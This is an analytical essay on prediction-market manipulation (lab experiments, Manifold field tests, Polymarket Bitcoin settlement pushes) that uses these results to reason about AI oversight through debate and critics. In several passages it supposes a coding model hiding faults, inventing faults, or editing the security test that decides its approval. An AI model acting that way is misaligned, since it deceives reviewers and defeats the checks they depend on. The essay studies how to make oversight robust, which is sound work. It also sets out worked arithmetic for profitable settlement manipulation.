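Under their alternative, copies of a model add information one after another, and the reviewer values each contribution only at the end. By then she puts the probability at 20%. She now judges that the remark moved her estimate too far, leaving it slightly worse than her original 10%, so the remark scores −0.05. The context scores 0.09. The copy that speaks first now has a reason to avoid misleading remarks, because a later copy can gain by correcting them.

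This scheme can fail when a sound argument costs too much to defend. In another of their examples, a sound argument favours the better of two options, but a low-cost rebuttal wrongly discredits it. The reply defending it costs 100, while choosing correctly is worth only 1. Nobody will make that reply, so the first copy does not make the sound argument. A reviewer could face the same problem if alleging a fault in the login change took one sentence but disproving it took a month of testing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how bad the outcome can get, based on the cost of defending the right answer.

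### How a manipulator can pay for better prices

Both schemes rely on later speakers to correct earlier ones. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) makes the strongest case that markets do this without any special defence. In its model, a manipulator accepts trading losses to move the price close to a target of his own. If the other traders are unsure of the target, his presence can make the price more accurate on average, because it gives them a reason to find out what the contract is worth.

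They adapted a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. A simple version has an informed trader, who knows what a contract is worth, and noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A dealer sees only the total order, so he can't tell who is buying, and he sets the price at his best estimate of the value. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the value around the starting price, and σ_u the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. In equilibrium:

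- The informed trader buys σ_u/σ_v contracts for each point by which the value exceeds the starting price.
- The dealer raises the price by σ_v/(2σ_u) points for each contract in the total order.
- The informed trader's expected profit is σ_v · σ_u/2.

Suppose the starting price is 50 and σ_v is 20. With σ_u at 10, an informed trader who knows that the contract is worth 70 buys 10 contracts. This raises the price to 60 on average, so she makes an average of 10 points per contract, or 100 in all. Her expected profit across all possible contract values is also 100. Now a manipulator joins, and nobody knows which way he will push the price. His trades raise σ_u to 20. The informed trader can hide a larger order among his, so she buys 20 contracts. The dealer now moves the price half as much for each contract, so the price still rises to 60 on average and her profit doubles to 200.

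So far the price is no more accurate than before. With or without the manipulator, it moves half the distance to the true value on average, and its typical error is about 14 points. The price becomes more accurate when the larger profit attracts more research. Suppose finding out the value costs 80. Without the manipulator, one trader will pay for it, but a second will not, because two informed traders would compete and earn only about 47 each. With the manipulator, two would earn about 94 each, so both do the research. A third stays out because three would earn only about 58 each. Competition between the two moves the price closer to the true value, and the typical error falls to about 11.5 points.

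The manipulator has therefore paid for the second trader's research. In terms of the inspection game, his losses increase the reward for inspecting, and the overseer doesn't have to fund that increase.

If traders know which way the manipulator is likely to push the price, they can adjust for it. Hanson and Oprea show that the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. Suppose everyone expects him to buy 30 contracts. The dealer subtracts 30 from the total order before setting the price, so only a departure from 30 moves the price. If the manipulator buys 45, the extra 15 contracts raise the price by 7.5 points, since each contract now moves it by half a point.

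A manipulator can distort a particular price even if the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average. Hanson stresses this distinction in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post replying to the commentator Matt Yglesias. Yglesias had argued that coal and oil companies might gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a misleading price weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson answered that these companies would attract better-informed traders eager to take their money, so the market should become more accurate as more such companies joined, though he added that this was not an absolute guarantee. An overseer who makes thousands of routine decisions might accept occasional distortions in return for more accurate prices overall, but one deciding whether to release a dangerous system has to rely on a single price, even if it is distorted.

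### What the other traders must know and afford

The improvement depends on traders expecting manipulation, though they don't need to know its direction. Suppose the manipulator joins the example above but the dealer still believes that σ_u is 10. The dealer treats the extra orders as a sign that someone has information and moves the price a full point for each contract, twice as much as he should. With one informed trader in the market, the typical error rises to about 22 points, which is worse than the 20 points from ignoring the market and guessing 50 every time.

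Traders also need enough money to take the other side. In the example, the informed trader spends about 600 on 10 contracts when there is no manipulator and about 1,200 on 20 contracts when there is one. If she had only 600, she could not take full advantage of the manipulator, however sure she was that the price was wrong. The model assumes that she can always find the money, that she doesn't mind risk, that trading is free, and that everyone knows how badly the manipulator wants to reach his target.

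In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), Smart, Mark and colleagues simulated markets in which a few very large bettors had biased views. These bettors moved the price temporarily, and the paper's theoretical analysis shows that the shift grows in proportion to their share of the market's capital. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other bettors copied one another and were slow to learn. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) found in a field experiment that distortions in real markets can also outlast the trades that cause them.

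Traders must also be able to discover the truth by paying for research. The second trader improves the price because she learns the real value. If a company let five copies of one model bet on whether the login change was safe, and all five misread the same line of code, their bets would push the price further from the truth. Independent errors would do less damage, but spending more on research doesn't by itself make the researchers independent.

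### Three laboratory tests

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarises a 2006 experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested an early form of the idea. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Some knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest knew the other. Nobody could work out the payment alone, but their combined information identified it.

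In the manipulated markets, half the traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, so they had a reason to push it up, and the other traders knew this. Prices were no less accurate than in markets without the bonus. The traders without a bonus allowed for the inflated offers by lowering the prices they would accept. For example, someone who might have bought at 60 would hold out for 50. The experiment therefore supports the claim that traders can correct for a bias when they know its direction.

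A manipulator usually cares about the price because someone will act on it. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who could watch the market but not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. The observers had no clues and earned money for naming the correct value. Some traders received a target value, chosen without regard to the truth, and earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who named it.

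These traders tried to move prices, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. Even without manipulators, prices reflected only part of what the traders collectively knew, but watching the market still helped the observers forecast.

In both experiments, manipulators paid for their own bad trades. Several also shared the same aim, so each had a reason to let the others bear the cost. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints and deliberately designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. A share was worth 100 if the event was "Black" and 0 if it was "White". Eight traders started each round with 300 units of play money and a private clue about the event. As before, each clue was right two times in three. If six of the eight clues pointed to Black, the best estimate of the share's value was 94.

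The single manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the true event. His pay did not depend on his trading profits or losses, only on how much of their money the forecasters watching the market put on the wrong event. He earned $6.25 if they put half of it there on average, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. The traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

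The correlation between the average price and the best estimate was 0.69 without manipulators and 0.02 with them. The extra money in the manipulated market doesn't explain the drop on its own. When Deck and colleagues gave the ordinary traders enough cash to match that market's total, without adding manipulators, the correlation was still 0.59.

The forecasters also did badly. Those with experience from an earlier session did no better than guessing, and the novices did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth. Following the price had led them towards the wrong event.

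These results come from one session per treatment. Each session had 20 rounds, but the same eight people traded throughout, so one unusual group could account for much of the difference. The experiment shows that a well-funded manipulator can make a market useless, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differed in several respects at once:

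| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Oprea and colleagues | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | Half the traders | Some of the traders | One at a time, with a third of the money |
| Aim | A higher price | Forecasts that matched a target unrelated to the truth | Forecasts that were wrong |
| Knew the true value | No | No | Yes |
| Bore their trading losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | No loss of accuracy | No evidence of worse forecasts | Price carried almost no information |

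The manipulator in the last experiment had a third of the money, so he could accept a large share of the other traders' offers. He took part in 57% of trades on average. In one round he took part in 82%, which held the price almost flat. His pay didn't depend on trading, so he had no reason to stop when he lost money. The other traders also couldn't correct for his influence by assuming he always pushed the price the same way. He wanted forecasters to choose whichever event was false, so the direction that helped him changed from round to round. The four people who played the role also used different tactics in the last four rounds. Two pushed the price away from the truth, one kept it flat and one moved it towards the truth.

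The manipulator's knowledge may have mattered as much as his budget. In Hanson and Oprea's account, informed traders make money at the manipulator's expense. Here the manipulator was the best-informed person in the market, and he made a profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which he was active, although he had no reason to care about trading profits. The ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average when he was present. Such losses would discourage anyone from paying for research, but the theory requires the manipulator's presence to encourage it.

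Deck and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2010 experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz. A robot trader that knew nothing about the asset bought early and sold late, whatever the price. It raised average prices when the asset was worth little and some human traders knew its exact value. It had little effect in other cases and didn't significantly change the final price. The robot made money, while both informed and uninformed human traders lost money. So manipulators' losses don't always fund the research that would expose them, even when the manipulators know nothing about the asset.

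An AI system under oversight is likely to resemble the manipulator in the experiment by Deck and colleagues. A coding model that hides a fault knows where it is, while the reviewers have only partial clues. If the model's main reward comes from getting the change approved, a small penalty for each misleading statement is like a trading loss the manipulator can easily afford. And if the model sometimes hides faults and sometimes invents them, its claims have no consistent bias that reviewers could learn to correct for.

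The manipulated market still contained useful information, though not in its prices. Manipulators took part in most of the trades but made only 22% of the bids and asks. The balance between unfilled offers to buy and to sell still varied with the true event, and the forecasters who earned most paid attention to it. Trading volume was also a warning sign, rising from about 16 trades per round without a manipulator to about 26 with one. An overseer might likewise learn more from reviewers' separate opinions than from a combined score that one active participant has shaped. But a manipulator who knew the overseer was watching unfilled offers could fake those too, and Deck and colleagues leave open how well that would work.

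An accurate price also does no good if the decision-maker won't use it. In another laboratory experiment, *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. This complicates Hanson and Oprea's argument, which requires traders to expect manipulation, because the same expectation that helps traders correct the price may make the decision-maker ignore it.

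In all three tests, a manipulator could change the asset's price but not its final payout. Correcting the price is not enough when someone can tamper with the outcome.

### When the natural opponent does not want an accurate price

The traders in Hanson and Oprea's model push the price towards the truth only because doing so is profitable. Often the person with the most reason to resist a manipulator has interests beyond trading profits. Khanna and Mathews (2010), in *Doing Battle with Short Sellers*, study a large, well-informed shareholder, or blockholder, defending a company against a short seller, who profits if its share price falls. A low price can do lasting harm if lenders or business partners take it as bad news and refuse to deal with the company.

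Suppose a bank is deciding whether to do business with the company, and a refusal would leave each share worth $1. If the bank agrees, a share is worth $1.14 on average when the blockholder has good news, $1.05 when his news is middling and $0.96 when it is bad. He wants the bank to agree when his news is good or middling, but he can convey his news only by buying shares. The bank will refuse if it knows the news is merely middling, so he has to buy the same amount in both cases to keep anyone from telling them apart. Middling news is twice as common as good news, so such a purchase brings the share price to $1.08.

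After middling news, the blockholder overpays by 3 cents on each share he buys in order to protect 5 cents on each share he already owns. After good news he gets a bargain, and he is tempted to buy more than usual. Another trader buys or sells one share at random, which gives him some cover. If his usual purchase is *q* shares and he buys *q* + 2, half the time the random trade hides the difference and the price stays at $1.08. Otherwise the price jumps to $1.14 and he makes nothing. The larger order pays whenever

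*½ · (q + 2) > q*

This is true when *q* is below 2, so his usual purchase has to be at least 2 shares. If it were smaller, he would give himself away by buying more after good news.

Now add a speculator who knows nothing about the company. She has secretly bet for or against it, with equal probability, and trades one share in the direction of her bet. Her trade makes the blockholder's order harder to read, so an order of *q* + 2 now escapes notice three times in four, and the condition becomes

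*¾ · (q + 2) > q*

This is true for any *q* below 6. One extra share of speculative trading therefore triples the purchase he needs, from 2 shares to 6, and raises his loss after middling news from 6 cents to 18. The purchase is worthwhile only if he already owns at least 7.2 shares, compared with 2.4 without the speculator. (These are model units, in which the speculator trades one share.) If he owns between 2.4 and 7.2 shares, he cannot reliably protect the company, and the bank may turn down business that would have benefited it.

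The blockholder is a better defender when an attack threatens more value. If a refusal after middling news would cost 7 cents per share instead of 5, with the other assumptions unchanged, a stake of about 4.5 shares is enough. He has more to protect and overpays slightly less on each share. Khanna and Mathews conclude that private owners may be able to stop the most destructive attacks themselves, while attacks that threaten less value are more likely to succeed.

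When nobody knows which way a speculator will trade, her trades make it easier for an informed trader to hide. In Hanson and Oprea's model, this improves accuracy by attracting more research. In the blockholder model, it can harm the company because the blockholder is more tempted to profit from good news, which makes it more expensive for him to signal that middling news is good enough.

Even when the blockholder wins, the price isn't accurate. After middling news, a share worth $1.05 trades at $1.08, because he needed the price to be too high. Something similar could happen with the login change if a critic invented a fault and the product team, which wanted to launch on time, paid for tests to disprove it. The team would have reason to rebut the objection, but not to mention the smaller doubts its tests had raised. The reviewer would correctly approve the change, but with more confidence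 than the evidence justified.

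## What happens in thin markets

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders entering the market when a price is wrong, but a thin market may not attract any. A thin market has few traders or little money, so one trade moves the price and few other traders correct it. The problem is worse when traders lack outside information, because they may then take the false price as a guide.

Thin markets are common. In *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 real-money markets on Kalshi and two Polymarket sites, three months before that year's US congressional elections, which the markets covered. In 87% of the markets, bettors had staked less than $10,000 in total. The group could see the waiting orders in some of these small markets, and it calculated that a $100 bet would move the price by at least 5 cents in 69% of those.

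A market can also attract a lot of money from very few people. Ten accounts made up 17% of Polymarket's congressional betting, and their bets covered 426 of the 470 races. One person can hold several accounts, so fewer than ten people may have placed those bets.

### The price of a false price

On Manifold, a website where anyone can open a market, traders deal with a program instead of with each other. The program holds *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, and its price for "yes" is *n* ÷ (*n* + *y*). If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. When a manipulator spends 105.5 units on "yes", the program adds 105.5 shares to its holdings of each kind, then gives him 201 "yes" shares to bring *y* × *n* back to 1,000,000. The price rises to 55%.

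If the event's true chance is 50%, his shares are worth 100.5 on average, so the false price costs him about 5 units. A trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn the same 5 units by pushing the price back. If the program held a hundred times as many shares, his loss and her gain would both be about 500.

In a thin market, lying costs little and correcting a lie earns little profit. As in the inspection game, no self-interested trader will look for the true chance if finding it takes more than 5 units' worth of effort.

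### Early field tests

The first field experiments suggested that false prices fade quickly. In 1998 Colin Camerer reported that he had placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so each bet made its horse look more popular than it was. The effect appears to have vanished within about 20 minutes, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, a 2025 paper by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi.

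But cancelling a bet removes its money from the pool, which moves the odds back even if nobody else reacts. So Camerer's result is better evidence that other bettors didn't follow his false bets than that they corrected them. Racegoers also see many similar races, so they may roughly agree on what the odds should be.

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tested an election market during the 2000 presidential race by making 15 bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange set up for research. They found no lasting effect. With so few bets in only two linked markets, they could easily have missed a small distortion that lasted for weeks.

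They also studied attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look like winners. They had a motive to do so because ordinary voters followed the betting "with feverish interest", according to a 1905 *Washington Post* article quoted in *When Predictions Become News*. The historical record shows that people tried to move these prices, but not what the prices would have been without those attempts.

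### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi solved that problem by betting at random in 817 Manifold markets, on subjects from AI progress to the Oscars. In each market they pushed the price up by five points, pushed it down by five points or did nothing, with equal probability. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

Manifold's users traded in a play currency. They couldn't turn it into cash, but they could donate it to charity at 100 units to the dollar, and they competed for places on leaderboards. The prices were still good forecasts. Events priced at about 40% happened about 40% of the time. The experimenters left out markets with fewer than ten traders or where moving the price five points would have cost more than 200 units, or $2. The average market had 27 traders.

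The bets opened a gap of ten points between the markets pushed up and the markets pushed down. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The 60-day figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points. Traders had undone a quarter of the distortion in the first week and less than half of it in two months. Without the 46 markets that had settled by day 60, the gap on that day was 5.9 points.

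Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the distortion had disappeared after one week. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature were unrelated to recovery.

| Feature of the market | Reversed, with the feature | Reversed, without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
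| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| More traders than the typical market | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| More comments than the typical market | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| More total trading than the typical market | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the same direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. These features weren't assigned at random, so busy markets may recover faster for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), only 37% of the distortion had disappeared after a week.

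Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Manifold later ran some markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 of these up or down by four points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The initial eight-point gap between the markets moved up and those moved down shrank to 4.6 points after six days, faster than in the main experiment, but the margin of error is nearly three points either way.

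Both experiments may understate what a determined manipulator could do, since each market received a single bet. But a change of four or five points is small enough to look reasonable, and traders might reverse a larger one sooner. Neither experiment could test this because each kept the size of the push constant.

### Why a false price can last

Suppose a trader believes an event has a 50% chance, and the price jumps to 55%. If she thinks the buyer has blundered, she bets against him. But he may know something she doesn't. Rasooly and Rozzi's model allows for this by giving her a new belief of

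*λp + (1 − λ)π*

where *p* is the price, π is her original belief and λ is the weight she puts on the price. If λ is 0.4, her belief rises to 52%. She now sees an error of three points instead of five, and she bets less against it. If λ is 1, she sees no error at all.

Learning from prices is usually sensible because people often buy for good reasons, and a manipulator takes advantage of this. Markets with a twin on Metaculus recovered faster, which fits this explanation, since traders who can look up a second estimate have less reason to trust the market price. That evidence is fairly weak, though, because only about 9% of the markets had a twin.

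The traders' limited money is the other part of the explanation. Rasooly and Rozzi's baseline simulation has 11 traders with 100 units each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 units, more than any one trader has. The traders dislike risk, so each bets only a little more against the new price, and together they reverse about 40% of the change even when none of them learns from the price. With 61 traders, they reverse 82%. If the original 11 learn from the price, with λ at 0.8, they reverse only 16%.

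### A large bettor among followers

A manipulator with deep pockets can keep betting instead of stopping after one trade. Smart and colleagues derive how far he can shift the price in their model. If he holds a share ρ of the market's money and always values the contract Δ points above the truth, the price settles too high by

*ρ × Δ*

A bettor who has 30% of the money and values a contract at 80% when the true probability is 50% keeps the price nine points too high. In the study's simulations, with 100 other bettors, a large bettor whose valuation was ten points too high needed about 40% of the money to reach the study's threshold for a meaningful error. Few people could afford that share of the betting on a heavily traded presidential race, but in a market where everyone else has $6,000 between them, it takes $4,000.

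The other bettors in these simulations receive a steady stream of independent clues about the truth, which is more than many real traders get. The team then made these bettors herd by having them mix the market price into their own estimates with a weight *h*. Small and moderate weights barely slowed the price's recovery from a shock. At the highest weights, the price recovered more slowly and could swing back and forth.

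Herding has another effect while the large bettor stays in the market. If bettors drop their old beliefs as soon as a new clue arrives, the model's equations imply a lasting error of

*ρΔ ÷ (1 − h(1 − ρ))*

In the example above, the nine-point error grows to about 14 points when *h* is 0.5 and to 24 when it is 0.9. When *h* is 1, nobody uses their own clues, and the price settles at the large bettor's 80%.

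Adding traders can make a market less safe. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, model traders who can't investigate a company, so they watch prices, trading volume and rumours for signs that an insider is buying. An insider who knows that the company will do badly can buy shares anyway, so that he looks like an insider with good news. The watchers then compete for shares, which raises the price, and he sells to them. More watchers increase the competition and therefore his profit, so manipulation becomes more tempting.

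Aggarwal and Wu also collected 142 manipulation cases from US Securities and Exchange Commission records for 1990 to 2001. Most took place in small, rarely traded markets where companies had to disclose little. The manipulators were typically insiders, brokers or others likely to be well informed. Prices rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards. The manipulators sold at higher prices in stocks that traded more actively, which fits the model if the extra trading came from watchers.

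The sample contains only people who were caught, so it can't show how common manipulation is. Manipulators on the large exchanges may be rarer or better at hiding.

Rasooly and Rozzi found that false prices faded faster in markets with more traders, which seems to contradict Aggarwal and Wu. They can both be right if a market's protection depends on how many traders have their own information, because traders who only watch the same price add money to the market but no new facts.

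### Large bets in election markets

In real markets it is often hard to tell who is manipulating, because trading records don't show motives. During the 2012 US presidential election, a large buyer backed Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi later studied the trading, and Rasooly and Rozzi call the episode an "apparent" manipulation attempt.

In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket, and Trump's odds rose for a time. Douglas Campbell, an economist who founded the rival platform Insight Prediction, doubted in DL News that Polymarket's price was accurate. Trump won, so anyone who had taken the trader for a manipulator and held a bet against him lost money. The result shows why traders hesitate to bet against a large buyer, although it doesn't prove that this buyer was better informed than the market.

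A smaller bet had a larger effect in California's 2026 race for governor. One Polymarket user spent more than $44,000 backing Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, and his implied chance of winning there rose as high as 96%, according to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site. Polls gave him about 4% of the vote, far too little to justify that price. Other traders bet against Mahan and the price gradually fell, but by then the *New York Post* and the *California Post* had run stories about a surge of support for him.

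The same report describes a CNN segment that used a Kalshi market to discuss who would be the next Speaker of the House. Total trading in that market came to $16,000. Judging by the waiting orders in markets of similar size, a few hundred dollars could move the odds by ten points.

Kalshi points to a busier market, on the Los Angeles mayoral primary, where a trader bet more than $1 million on the candidate Spencer Pratt. The company told reporters that this moved the odds for only nine seconds (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026). Kalshi chose this example and has an obvious interest in the claim.

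If the claim is right, it also conflicts with one of Rasooly and Rozzi's conjectures. They expect a distortion of a given size to last longer in a very rich market, because it costs more to undo and because a very expensive bet looks more like inside knowledge. Nobody has run the randomised experiment that would settle this. The good record of older prediction markets doesn't settle it either, because much of that record comes from sites that capped each trader's stake, as Smart and colleagues point out.

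### One critic and one judge

A debate with one critic and one judge resembles a very thin market. Only the critic gains by correcting a false claim, and if it misses the fault, no outsider can step in and profit by correcting it. Mahan's price eventually came down, but a reviewer who has to approve or reject the login change reads the verdict once, so a correction a week later comes too late. A false claim will therefore probably survive more often with one critic than with several who can investigate independently. This is an inference from markets that none of the market experiments tested.

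The comparison is loose in one important respect. A trader who knows the truth can move the price only as far as her money and appetite for risk allow, but a critic who has found a password that the new code wrongly accepts can change the judge's mind completely if the judge can try it. Outside information may therefore matter more in oversight than the number of objectors. A judge has something like the second estimate on Metaculus if she can run the code, but not if she can only read what the critic writes.

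Judges who see one another's verdicts resemble traders who copy one another. Suppose someone has wrongly rated the login change 90% likely to be safe, while any judge who read only the code would say 40%. Each new judge sees only the latest rating and averages it with its own estimate. If the two count equally, the third judge reports about 46%. If the latest rating gets nine-tenths of the weight, the tenth judge still reports 57%. The reviewer sees ten ratings above 50% and believes that ten judges have approved the change, although each would have rated it 40% on its own. Panels made of copies of one AI model already showed some of this conformity when they discussed their verdicts.

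Rasooly and Rozzi's method would make a good test. An experimenter could take several hundred code changes, some sound and some faulty, and show judges a false starting rating for each that is randomly too high or too low. The experimenter would show a control group no rating, and then measure how much of the gap between the high and low groups remained after the critics made their arguments. The test should vary the number of critics, whether judges can run the code, and whether they see earlier verdicts.

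AI judges are easier to test than markets because the experimenter can reset a judge and show it the same change again with the opposite false rating. Each change serves as its own comparison, so the experiment needs fewer changes. If the gap closed as completely with one critic as with ten, the number of objectors would matter less than the market evidence suggests. If ten critics built from one model did no better than one, but critics with separate evidence did, an overseer should spend money on tests and varied sources before paying for more critics.

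## When the payoff rule is the weak point

Traders correct a false price because they expect the contract to pay out according to the truth. If someone can change how the contract settles, traders no longer have that reason to correct the price.

Suppose two reviewers bet on whether the login change will pass the company's official security test, and the coding model can edit the test. One reviewer has found a password that lets strangers in, but if she knows the model has edited the test, she should still bet that the change will pass, and so should her opponent. More traders, money or research would only bring the market price closer to the result of the edited test.

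### Pushing Bitcoin across the line

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, first posted June 2026) found strong evidence that traders were manipulating the settlement of a Polymarket contract. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new one opens every five minutes. A trader who holds "up" contracts can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting level, so that the contracts pay out. She loses money on the Bitcoin but gains more on the contracts.

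Polymarket took both prices from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Enough buying or selling on Binance, the biggest exchange, can move the combined price, even though nobody can easily trade on every exchange at once. This is because other traders profit from any gap between exchanges, which keeps prices within a few hundredths of a percent of each other.

Suppose a trader has paid 5 cents each for 20,000 "up" contracts. Ten seconds before the close, Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price and "up" has only a 1% chance. She buys $1 million of Bitcoin, which raises the price by 0.04%. Because the price climbs as she buys, she overpays by 0.02% on average, or $200. The price then falls back, and selling the Bitcoin costs her another $200 in the same way. Fees of 0.01% on each trade add $200, so the push costs $600. If it raises her chance of winning to 34%,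 it adds $6,600 to her expected payout. (Dai and colleagues observed chances like these two. The other figures are invented.)

A push pays whenever

*N · Δp > C*

where *N* is the number of contracts she holds, Δ*p* is the increase in her chance of winning, and *C* is the cost of moving the price. In the example, about 1,820 contracts are enough. Traders exchanged about 105,000 in the median five-minute period. Binance's Bitcoin trading over the same five minutes was worth about 30 times as much, but the manipulator has to outweigh only the last ten seconds of it.

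### How the pushes show up

Dai and colleagues looked for patterns that only manipulation would explain well. After the contract launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period, compared with the months before any such contract existed. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, when a small push is most likely to decide the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should have lasted.

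To find individual cases, the team scored each period by dividing the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the period. If buying and selling usually differ by $20,000 but differ by $400,000 at the end, the score is 20. The team flagged the top tenth of periods (1,613 of 16,073), which scored about 16 or more. The score doesn't depend on the contract's price or on who won.

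A side that traders had rated at least 90% likely to win lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods and 34% of the time in flagged periods with a push against it. This alone doesn't prove intent, since a large order moves the price whatever the buyer's reason. Dealers who had sold "up" contracts, for example, might buy Bitcoin to protect themselves. But a nearly decided contract barely changes in value when Bitcoin moves, so a dealer has little to protect. A dealer would also probably buy gradually as the risk built up, but the buying came in a burst at the end.

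The blockchain records every trade, so the team could also work out who gained. It labelled 821 accounts as likely manipulators because each had traded in at least five flagged periods and made at least $2,000 in them. The table gives total profits over eight weeks.

| Group | Flagged periods | Other periods |
|---|---|---|
| Likely manipulators | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers (dealers who continually offer to buy and sell) | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
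| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Choosing accounts by their profits guarantees the group looks profitable, so some of the $8.2 million is probably luck. The same accounts roughly broke even in other periods, which suggests they had no general skill at predicting Bitcoin.

The dealers were the manipulators' natural opponents, but they didn't correct anything. When a period neared its close with the outcome still undecided, they cut the amount they offered to trade near the current price by about 64%. This protected them but left the settlement as easy to move as before.

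### Harm to Bitcoin's own price

Dai and colleagues also argue that the pushes make Bitcoin easier to trade but make its price reflect less of what informed buyers know. In their model, a dealer who sees a late purchase can't tell whether the buyer knows something or is trying to move the price above the level at which a contract pays out, so he raises his price less than he otherwise would.

This also hurts people who hold the contract and never trade Bitcoin. Suppose an early sale has lowered the price below the starting level. An ordinary late purchase would once have brought it back, but the dealer now suspects that the buyer is trying to push the price up, and raises it too little. In the study's numerical example, a buyer pays 50 cents for an "up" contract that has only a 47% chance of paying.

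Hanson and Oprea reached a more hopeful conclusion about uninformed orders because, in their model, the orders attract more research. Dai and colleagues fix the chance that an informed trader turns up, so their model excludes that benefit. It also assumes that a manipulator who enters replaces any informed trader in the final moments, so part of the loss comes from that assumption. The measured reversals ended within about ten seconds, so the practical harm to people who trade Bitcoin may be small. For the contract itself, extra research would help little, because the most profitable thing to learn would be which way the manipulator was going to push the price.

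### Longer contracts and averaged prices

One of the study's two proposed repairs is a longer contract. Over a longer period, Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price, so a push of a given size decides the result less often. In the model, the chance that a push can change the result falls towards zero as the period grows. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract supports this. It settled by the same rule and was heavily traded, but the imbalance at its close rose by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

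The other fix is to settle on an average price. Polymarket adopted this in August 2026, after press reports of the study, and from 14 August it averaged the price over the last 60 seconds. With that average, a push confined to the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by a sixth as much. To get the same effect, the trader in the example would have to buy $6 million of Bitcoin and move its price by 0.24%. She would buy six times as much and overpay by six times the percentage, so the push would cost $15,600, including fees, to gain $6,600.

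She could instead hold the price up for the whole minute. If each $1 million push fades after ten seconds, she would need six, at a total cost of $3,600, which still looks profitable. But she would have to start a minute before the close, when she knows less about how far the price needs to move, and other traders would have time to sell against her. Dai and colleagues found little sign that anyone switched to this method. It might be worth trying for someone with many more contracts.

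The results after the change are the best evidence that the earlier pushes were manipulation. In the 79 days before it, pushes against a side rated at least 90% likely to win succeeded 27% of the time. In the 79 days from 14 August, they succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the same underdogs in ordinary periods. The team had labelled 921 accounts as manipulators before the change, and those accounts' profits in flagged periods fell from $7.4 million to $8,000. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the team had picked accounts with unusually good results and only 323 of them kept trading, but the drop in the pushes' success rate doesn't depend on how the team chose the accounts.

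### Traders who decide the result

Averaging works because the manipulator can distort Bitcoin's price only briefly. It doesn't help if the traders control the event itself. For example, an engineer who has bet that the new login system will launch late can delay it.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model two such traders, Alice and Bob. Each has some private information and casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice trades first. Bob may or may not trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

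When Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice can collude without communicating. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents, and a program uses a standard logarithmic rule to pay each trader for moving it closer to the final payout. Alice moves the price to 80 cents, which commits her to voting 1. Bob can join her by moving the price to $1 and also voting 1, which earns him 0.22 units. Or he can oppose her by voting 0, which makes the payout 50 cents, and moving the price back to 50 cents. This also earns him 0.22 units. In equilibrium he joins her, and she earns 0.47 units. If she had moved the price above 80 cents, he would have earned more by opposing her than by joining her.

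The final price then predicts the payout perfectly, but neither reflects Bob's private information. The organiser who funds the program has paid for a prediction that the traders made true. With this pricing rule, the market is informative only if Bob is at least 80% likely to stay out of it, and often the probability must be higher. Barring people who decide an outcome from betting on it is therefore a useful safeguard, but the organiser has to know who they are.

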